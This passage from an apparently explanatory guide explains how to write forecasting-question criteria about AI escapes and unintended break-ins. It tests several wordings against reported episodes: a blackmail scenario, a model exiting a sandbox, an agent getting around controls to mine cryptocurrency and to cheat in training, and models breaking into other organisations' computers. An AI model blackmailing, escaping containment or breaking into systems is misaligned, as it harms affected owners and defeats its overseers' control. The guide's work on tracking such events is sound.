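A 14-day wait would have ended on August 4, and the answer would have been April. A six-month wait runs until January 21, 2027, and the answer will be January 2026 unless an earlier incident emerges. The January incident emerged 50 days into the wait, so two months would have been enough, but nobody could have known that in July.

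A yes-or-no question doesn't need the six-month wait. Once a break-in has met every condition, finding an earlier one within the event window doesn't change the YES, so waiting six months would add little beyond waiting 14 days. A drafter who borrows the ASL-3 clause should first check whether the question asks "when" or "whether".

### What waiting costs

A waiting period ties up traders' money. At an interest rate of 5% a year, $1 paid in nine months is worth about 96 cents today. Unless the platform pays interest on open positions, a NO share could trade at 96 cents even if every trader were certain it would pay out. A reader might mistake the missing four cents for a 4% chance of an escape. With a 14-day wait, the difference is only about a fifth of a cent.

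Feedback also comes late. If a question about 2027 resolves NO at the end of September 2028, its earliest forecasters wait 21 months for a score. The resolver can help a little by posting a note when the event window ends that no qualifying event is known so far. This note shouldn't count as a resolution.

The question may also stay open to forecasts after the answer is practically known. If a platform averages scores over the days a question is open, someone who moves to 99% after a company admits an escape can collect nearly perfect scores for the rest of the wait. Closing the question to new forecasts at the end of the event window limits this but also stops people from responding to later evidence. That's probably worth it for a scoring platform. A prediction market has more reason to stay open, because the price during the wait shows how much traders doubt the first report. The "Other"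 option in the ASL-3 market ended at 98%.

### Reopening a resolved question

Even a long wait will miss some discoveries, and the drafter should decide in advance which of them can change the answer:

> After resolution, the answer changes only if the resolver overlooked evidence that was public before the disclosure deadline, or if the author of a source that a YES depended on withdraws a required fact within one year. An event that becomes public after the disclosure deadline does not change a NO.

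Overlooked evidence is the clearest reason to reopen a question. For example, if a question covered a developer's own machines and a resolver had answered NO in February 2026 because only a technical paper had mentioned ROME's cryptocurrency mining, that answer would already have been wrong under the criteria when it was given.

An event discovered after the deadline should not reverse a NO, because forecasters knew that the evidence had to appear by a certain date and took this into account. Otherwise, a NO would never be final. The platform should instead add a note to the question, so that anyone who uses the result as evidence about AI escapes can see that it was a false NO.

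In the January example, a question with an explicit disclosure deadline of February 1 should stay NO after Anthropic's announcement. If the only condition was that a break-in had happened by January 31, and February 1 was just the scheduled resolution date, there would be a strong case for changing the answer to YES. Many forecasters would feel cheated by either answer, which is a good reason to state the disclosure deadline in the question.

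The arguments about retractions are more evenly balanced. A forecaster scored on a break-in that never happened has a fair complaint, and a platform that awards points can correct the scores fairly easily. Recovering real money after a payout is much harder, so a market like Polymarket or Kalshi should probably leave out the one-year rule and use a longer settling period.

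## A complete set of criteria, tested on the real episodes

A question with all of these clauses fits in roughly 300 words. This one is for readers who want to know whether AI systems will break into other people's computers when nobody meant them to:

> **Title:** Will an AI system break into another organisation's computers in 2027 without anyone intending it? **Purpose:** To track unintended break-ins by AI systems, including those that begin in tests. **Event:** An AI system gains access, without the owner's permission, to a computer system that belongs to someone other than its developer, operator or tester. The AI system may be unreleased or still in training. Failed attempts do not count. **Exclusions:** The event does not count if a person meant the AI system to enter that computer system, if the computer system was simulated, or if its owner had offered it as a target. **Sources:**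 Any source may alert the resolver, but the facts must come from documents by parties with direct knowledge of them. If these documents disagree, the one with more direct evidence prevails. **Confirmation:** The developer, operator, tester, owner, or an investigator whom the developer did not pay must publicly confirm each required fact. Different parties may confirm different facts. Nobody has to call the event an escape. **Dates:** The first access must happen between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC). The evidence must be public by September 30, 2028; otherwise the answer is NO. The question resolves YES 14 days after the evidence is complete, unless new evidence refutes a condition. If a source disputes a fact with evidence, the resolver may extend this wait once, by 30 days. **Fallback:** If these criteria do not settle a case, [named panel] decides by the purpose above and publishes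 its reasons. If a required fact remains doubtful, the answer is NO. If the facts are clear but the panel cannot choose between two readings, it annuls the question.

The title includes the year so that the date is still there when somebody copies only the question into a spreadsheet. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, recommends putting a date in the question itself for this reason.

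### How the parts work together

The criteria appear in the order a resolver applies them. The event comes first because the other criteria matter only if it happened. The exclusions come next, followed by the rules on proof and dates. The fallback is last because it applies only to cases the other criteria don't settle.

The purpose line applies only in the fallback. Otherwise, a trader could argue that the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's tests fits the purpose, even though the text plainly excludes failed attempts.

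A short disclosure window can also make the confirmation requirement too strict, even when each clause is sensible on its own. Suppose an AI breaks into a company on December 1. The company announces on December 20 that an unknown AI agent got in, and 60 days later, on February 18, the developer admits that the agent was its own and that nobody had meant it to attack. A delay that long is plausible, since Google kept quiet for about two months. Under the model text, the question resolves YES in early March. If the disclosure window ended on January 31, it would resolve NO because the confirmation came too late. With the same short window but no confirmation requirement, it could have resolved YES on the company's announcement.

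The presumption of NO makes it important that the system's owner and investigators are on the list of parties who may confirm. A developer might admit that its model reached "an external system" without saying whose it was. Ownership would then be in doubt, so the answer would be NO unless the owner or an investigator confirmed whose system it was. If a drafter removed those two from the list, the developer could keep the answer at NO by withholding that detail.

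### Four wordings, seven episodes

For a question about unintended break-ins, three of the seven episodes should count: the one at Hugging Face and the two that began in Irregular's evaluations. The other four should not, because the blackmail scenario was fictional, a tester asked for the Mythos Preview exit, ROME misused its own developer's hardware, and the serious attempts in AISI's tests failed.

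The model text competes here with three shorter wordings. All three ask whether an AI system "escapes its developer's control or breaks into someone else's computers", and they differ only in the rule that follows:

- News suffices: credible news reports decide, and nothing excludes tests.
- Tests excluded: events during an evaluation, red-team exercise or other safety test don't count.
- Officials only: a government, regulator, law-enforcement agency or international organisation must have reported the event.

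The table treats each episode as if it were the only one in the event window, with the dates moved to fit.

| Episode | Should count | News suffices | Tests excluded | Officials only | Model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | NO | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Claude Mythos Preview, sandbox exit | NO | YES | NO | NO | NO |
| ROME, cryptocurrency mining | NO | YES | YES | NO | NO |
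| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | YES | YES | NO | NO | YES |
| Claude models, Irregular | YES | YES | NO | NO | YES |
| AISI's cyber tests | NO | YES | NO | NO | NO |
| OpenAI models, Irregular | YES | YES | NO | NO | YES |

A few cells are judgement calls. Under "news suffices", the AISI row is YES because a resolver would probably take "went rogue" in a headline to mean the agents had escaped control, though a stricter resolver could answer NO. ROME is YES under "tests excluded" because it happened in training and "escapes its developer's control" is loose enough to cover it.

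News reports alone produce three false YES results and no false NOs. The blanket exclusion produces one false YES and three false NOs, which makes it the worst of the four for this purpose.

The officials-only wording resolves NO on every episode, including three that should have resolved YES. On these episodes, it does no better than a question that could never resolve YES. The California governor's remark about "dozens of recent incidents" comes closest to producing a YES, but it doesn't identify any of the incidents.

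### The same episodes for a different purpose

Now suppose the reader wants to know whether AI systems will get past the controls meant to contain them, without anyone asking them to. Hugging Face still counts, and ROME now does too, because its researchers report that the agent got around a control. Neither Irregular case counts, because somebody had left the connection open.

The answers in the table stay the same, but different ones are now wrong:

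| Wording | Break-ins: false YES | Break-ins: false NO | Containment: false YES | Containment: false NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News suffices | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tests excluded | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Officials only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Model text | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The blanket exclusion goes from worst to best, with a single mistake, but that mistake is missing the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still describes the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. A drafter who only counted errors would choose a wording that misses the most important event. It helps to mark in advance one or two rows that the wording must classify correctly.

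News reports are poor sources here because journalists use "escape" for both kinds of event. On July 31, 2026, the page summary of *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) said that models "broke free of sandbox". Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), which covered the same Anthropic announcement on the same day, reported that internet access had been "inadvertently left available". *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) even attributes to Anthropic the statement that the models "managed to escape". A resolver who relied on Muncaster or Alspach would answer the containment question wrongly.

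### Redrafting after a failed row

The model text fails the containment test on both Irregular rows, so the drafter might add a condition that the AI must also have circumvented a control. This corrects those two rows but leaves ROME wrong, because its agent entered nobody else's computers. The event itself has to change:

> An event counts if an AI system gets past a technical control that its developer, operator or tester had set up to confine it. It does not count if a person meant the system to get past that control, or if the control was part of a simulation.

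With a new title and purpose line to match, this version gets all seven rows right. It also covers rare training episodes, not listed in the table, in which Claude Mythos Preview got round network restrictions to cheat. Those episodes arguably should count. But if every large training run produces a few, forecasters will put the question near 100% and nobody will learn much from it. The drafter might then ask how many developers will disclose such an event, or require that the AI stayed outside its controls for more than a day.

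The model question could have a similar problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed unintended break-ins in 2026, so forecasters would probably start with a high probability of another in 2027. A version that required, for example, at least three affected organisations in one incident might be more informative.

The counts above are not error rates, because the table includes only episodes that somebody disclosed and omits the quiet escapes that a question is most likely to miss. The model text's clauses were also written with these episodes in mind, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even if the seven episodes were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 35%, since a text with that error rate would still get all seven right about 5% of the time.

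A fairer test uses cases the drafter hasn't seen. A colleague can invent ten short ones, half of them awkward, and ask two other people to resolve them using only the written criteria. If the two disagree on a case, a sentence in the criteria probably needs work.

### Cases that the text does not foresee

In one such invented case, a user asks an AI agent to cancel a subscription with a supplier. The agent can't find the right button, comes across a supplier employee's password in a shared folder, and uses it to cancel the subscription from inside the supplier's billing system. The user meant the agent to use the supplier's website but not its billing system. The model text doesn't specify whether those are one computer system or two, and the exclusion for human intent depends on the answer.

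The fallback sends this case to a panel, which decides by the question's declared purpose. A break-in happened that nobody intended, so the panel should answer YES. Without a declared purpose, the panel would have to guess what the drafter wanted.

It's best to name the panel before the question opens. Gil describes a bet made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what would count as "regularly" or as a restaurant. The two sides had to find an arbiter when both could already see which reading would help them.

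Some platforms won't accept a panel. Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that might be among the top 1% in impact. A council member has to find the answer that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus may appoint a replacement if the member is unavailable. Drafters on Kalshi or Polymarket can't choose the resolver, so they should name the platform's own resolver in the fallback and focus on the purpose line.

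Panels can't supply missing facts either. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, leaves many questions to a resolution council's best estimate. One entry, marked as possibly unresolvable, is about how likely the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. For a separate question about extinction risk, the list includes a caution that a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A council can judge whether a published escape incident fits the question's wording, but it can't find one that a developer has kept secret.

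The presumption of NO covers doubts about facts and also ensures that the question can always resolve to YES or NO. Metaculus warns about questions with no clear route to NO, where the only realistic outcomes are YES and annulment. "Did any AI system break into anything in 2027?" would be one of these if NO required proof that no break-in had occurred anywhere.

Annulment is for cases where the facts are clear but the text isn't, and it should be rare. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader argues that a demand for annulment is a strong sign that the market shouldn't be annulled, since people rarely ask for their money back on a winning bet. The same trader suggests settling at a percentage as a compromise. That works for a market, where it divides the money, but it is awkward for anyone keeping a record of whether escapes happened.

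Early clarifications can prevent some annulments. Metaculus is most willing to clarify a question that hasn't been open long, or where the new text adds detail without substantially changing the meaning. It also sets a higher standard of evidence for complaints raised only after a question has closed. A trader in the Manifold discussion points out that whoever asks the creator about an odd reading may not be the first to see the reply, so somebody else can profit from the insight. Publishing clarifications at an announced time would reduce this problem.

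Late clarifications are more dangerous. DeFi Rate describes a Polymarket contract on whether Donald Trump would say "China" at a cryptocurrency summit. Trump did mention China, but Polymarket then issued a clarification that the remark didn't count, and the contract resolved NO. DeFi Rate also cites an analysis which found that UMA's token holders had never overturned a Polymarket clarification. A drafter can add a sentence to guard against this:

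> The resolver may publish clarifications while the question is open. A clarification may settle an unclear term but may not reverse the plain meaning of the text, and it does not apply to events that were public before it was published.

This would have settled little in the billing example, where the meaning wasn't plain. There the panel still has to decide.

### Two platforms and one halftime show

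Two platforms can also reach different answers from the same facts. In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform during the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced without a microphone during Bad Bunny's set and seemed to mouth the lyrics. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports trading volume of more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform and more than $10 million on Polymarket's contract.

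Polymarket resolved YES. Kalshi declared the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, which gave YES holders 26 cents a share and NO holders 74 cents. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes this as essentially giving out refunds, but a trader who had paid 60 cents for a YES share would have lost 34 cents on Kalshi and gained 40 cents on Polymarket.

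The wording explains part of the difference. Polymarket asked whether Cardi B "performs live and in person", left "performs" undefined, and named the broadcast footage and a consensus of credible reporting as its sources. Kalshi's rules were longer and worse, because they listed dancing as a way to perform and then excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", as Next Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* shows.

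But Kalshi's text alone could have led to three different payouts. One trader went through the rules clause by clause and concluded that the answer was undeniably YES. A Kalshi spokesperson told CBS News that the rules were clear, that dancing in the background didn't count, and that the only doubt was whether Cardi B had been singing. A resolver who agreed and saw no proof of singing could have answered NO. Kalshi instead used a rule for outcomes it can't determine. It had earlier told its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, in a filing that this rule lets the exchange set "a fair payout allocation" when data are missing or something else prevents a determination. So the choice between YES, NO and a split depended on who was deciding and what powers they had.

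The same could easily happen with an AI escape. In the billing case, Kalshi might settle at the last price, Polymarket's voters might follow the headlines, and a Metaculus administrator might annul the question. A policy analyst comparing the three prices beforehand would be comparing forecasts of different outcomes, even if the questions were worded identically.

Steptoe, a law firm that wrote about the dispute, recommends limiting discretionary settlement and telling traders in advance how the platform will handle ambiguity. It also advises testing contracts before trading opens against partial participation and surprise appearances. For an escape question, the equivalent test case is a model that only partly escapes.

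### How often careful questions still fail

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote forecasting questions from news articles and company reports. Other agents checked each question for quality, ambiguity, and whether an agent could resolve it. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 (about one in nine) remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. These questions were all due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025.

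An experienced forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand. Three needed annulment, which gives an estimated rate of 3.9% with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The paper therefore claims that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. That figure falls inside the interval, so the sample is too small to show that the automated questions were better.

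The annulment rate can also miss ambiguity, because a question with a badly ambiguous clause will still resolve smoothly if the outcome never depends on that clause. All three failures in the sample came from missing data. A government shutdown stopped one source from collecting it, and in the other two cases the permitted sources never published what the question needed. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That is about twice the estimated annulment rate, and probably closer to the figure a reviewer would want.

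The automated resolver made four mistakes on the same 100 questions, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%). One was a false YES, one was a false NO, and the other two were answers to questions it should have annulled. The resolver used three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro and one running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to break ties. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, or 8.7%. On their own, they would not have annulled any. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

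An escape question would probably do worse than these averages. The questions in the study covered subjects such as court cases, hurricanes and interest rates, and none ran for longer than about three months. Bosse and colleagues also found that the hardest questions to resolve included those that required verifying that an obscure event had not happened. Resolving an AI break-in question as NO requires the same kind of check. Newer models may make fewer careless mistakes, but they would still lack evidence if no incident report existed.

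Resolving a question manually took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest questions. The average is just under the 15 minutes that Metaculus allows.

### An early-warning version and a high-stakes version

The model text treats a false YES and a false NO as about equally bad, but many users won't. A false YES would waste an afternoon for a security team that wants early warning, but it could cost an insurer millions if its policy pays out on a YES.

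Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real event is 30%, and that looser wording cuts the chance of a false NO from 40% to 10% when there is an event but raises the chance of a false YES from 1% to 10% when there isn't. The looser wording then prevents a false NO in 9% of all cases (0.30 × 0.30) and adds a false YES in 6.3% (0.70 × 0.09). It is worth using if a false NO is more than 0.7 times as bad as a false YES, so the security team should choose it but the insurer shouldn't.

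| Part | Early warning | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Attempts count, and so does misuse of the developer's own systems | As in the model text |
| Confirmation | One party, or a news organisation's own investigation | Two parties with separate records, at least one of them not the developer |
| Event window | One month, repeated, based on the date of disclosure | One year, based on the date of first access |
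| Further time for evidence | None | 12 months |
| Wait before YES | 3 days | 60 days |
| Doubtful facts | Balance of evidence | NO |
| Unforeseen cases | One named judge, within a week | Panel of three, with written reasons |

The early-warning version would count five of the seven episodes, all except the blackmail scenario and the requested sandbox exit. The high-stakes version would count only the Hugging Face episode, because in both Irregular cases the developer's account is the only detailed public confirmation. This version allows an extra three months for evidence because a second confirmation takes time. Its 60-day wait is longer than any known delay before a company revised its first account.

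An early-warning question can also track the developer's reaction. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* comes from a study of which questions experts find most informative. It resolves YES if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost them at least $5 million after it has shown power-seeking behaviour, such as taking a large amount of computing power or opening a bank account by itself. A shutdown is easier to observe than a motive, but the question would stay open if the developer retrained the system and carried on. The market price therefore partly reflects how developers respond to such behaviour.

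### Reviewing someone else's draft

A reviewer can check most drafts in half an hour:

- Read the criteria without the title and write a title for them. If the drafter's title promises more or less than yours, one of the two has to change.
- Decide which of the seven episodes should count for the drafter's purpose, and only then apply the text to them.
- Name a document that could prove each condition. Delete any condition for which you can't think of one.
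- Look for a word that the text defines twice, as Kalshi did with "performs" and "performance".
- Check whether a named source is the subject of the question or just a way to find the truth. Metaculus assumes the latter unless the author says otherwise.
- Work out what happens if the AI gets in on the last day of the event window and its developer admits this three months later.
- Find out who could prevent a YES by saying nothing.
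- Describe a realistic way for the question to resolve NO, as well as one for YES.
- Ask who resolves questions on that platform, how long they will spend on this one, and whether they have the power to follow the fallback.
- Give the draft to an AI forecaster and read its reasoning. As FutureSearch points out, if it spends its effort on what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are still too loose.
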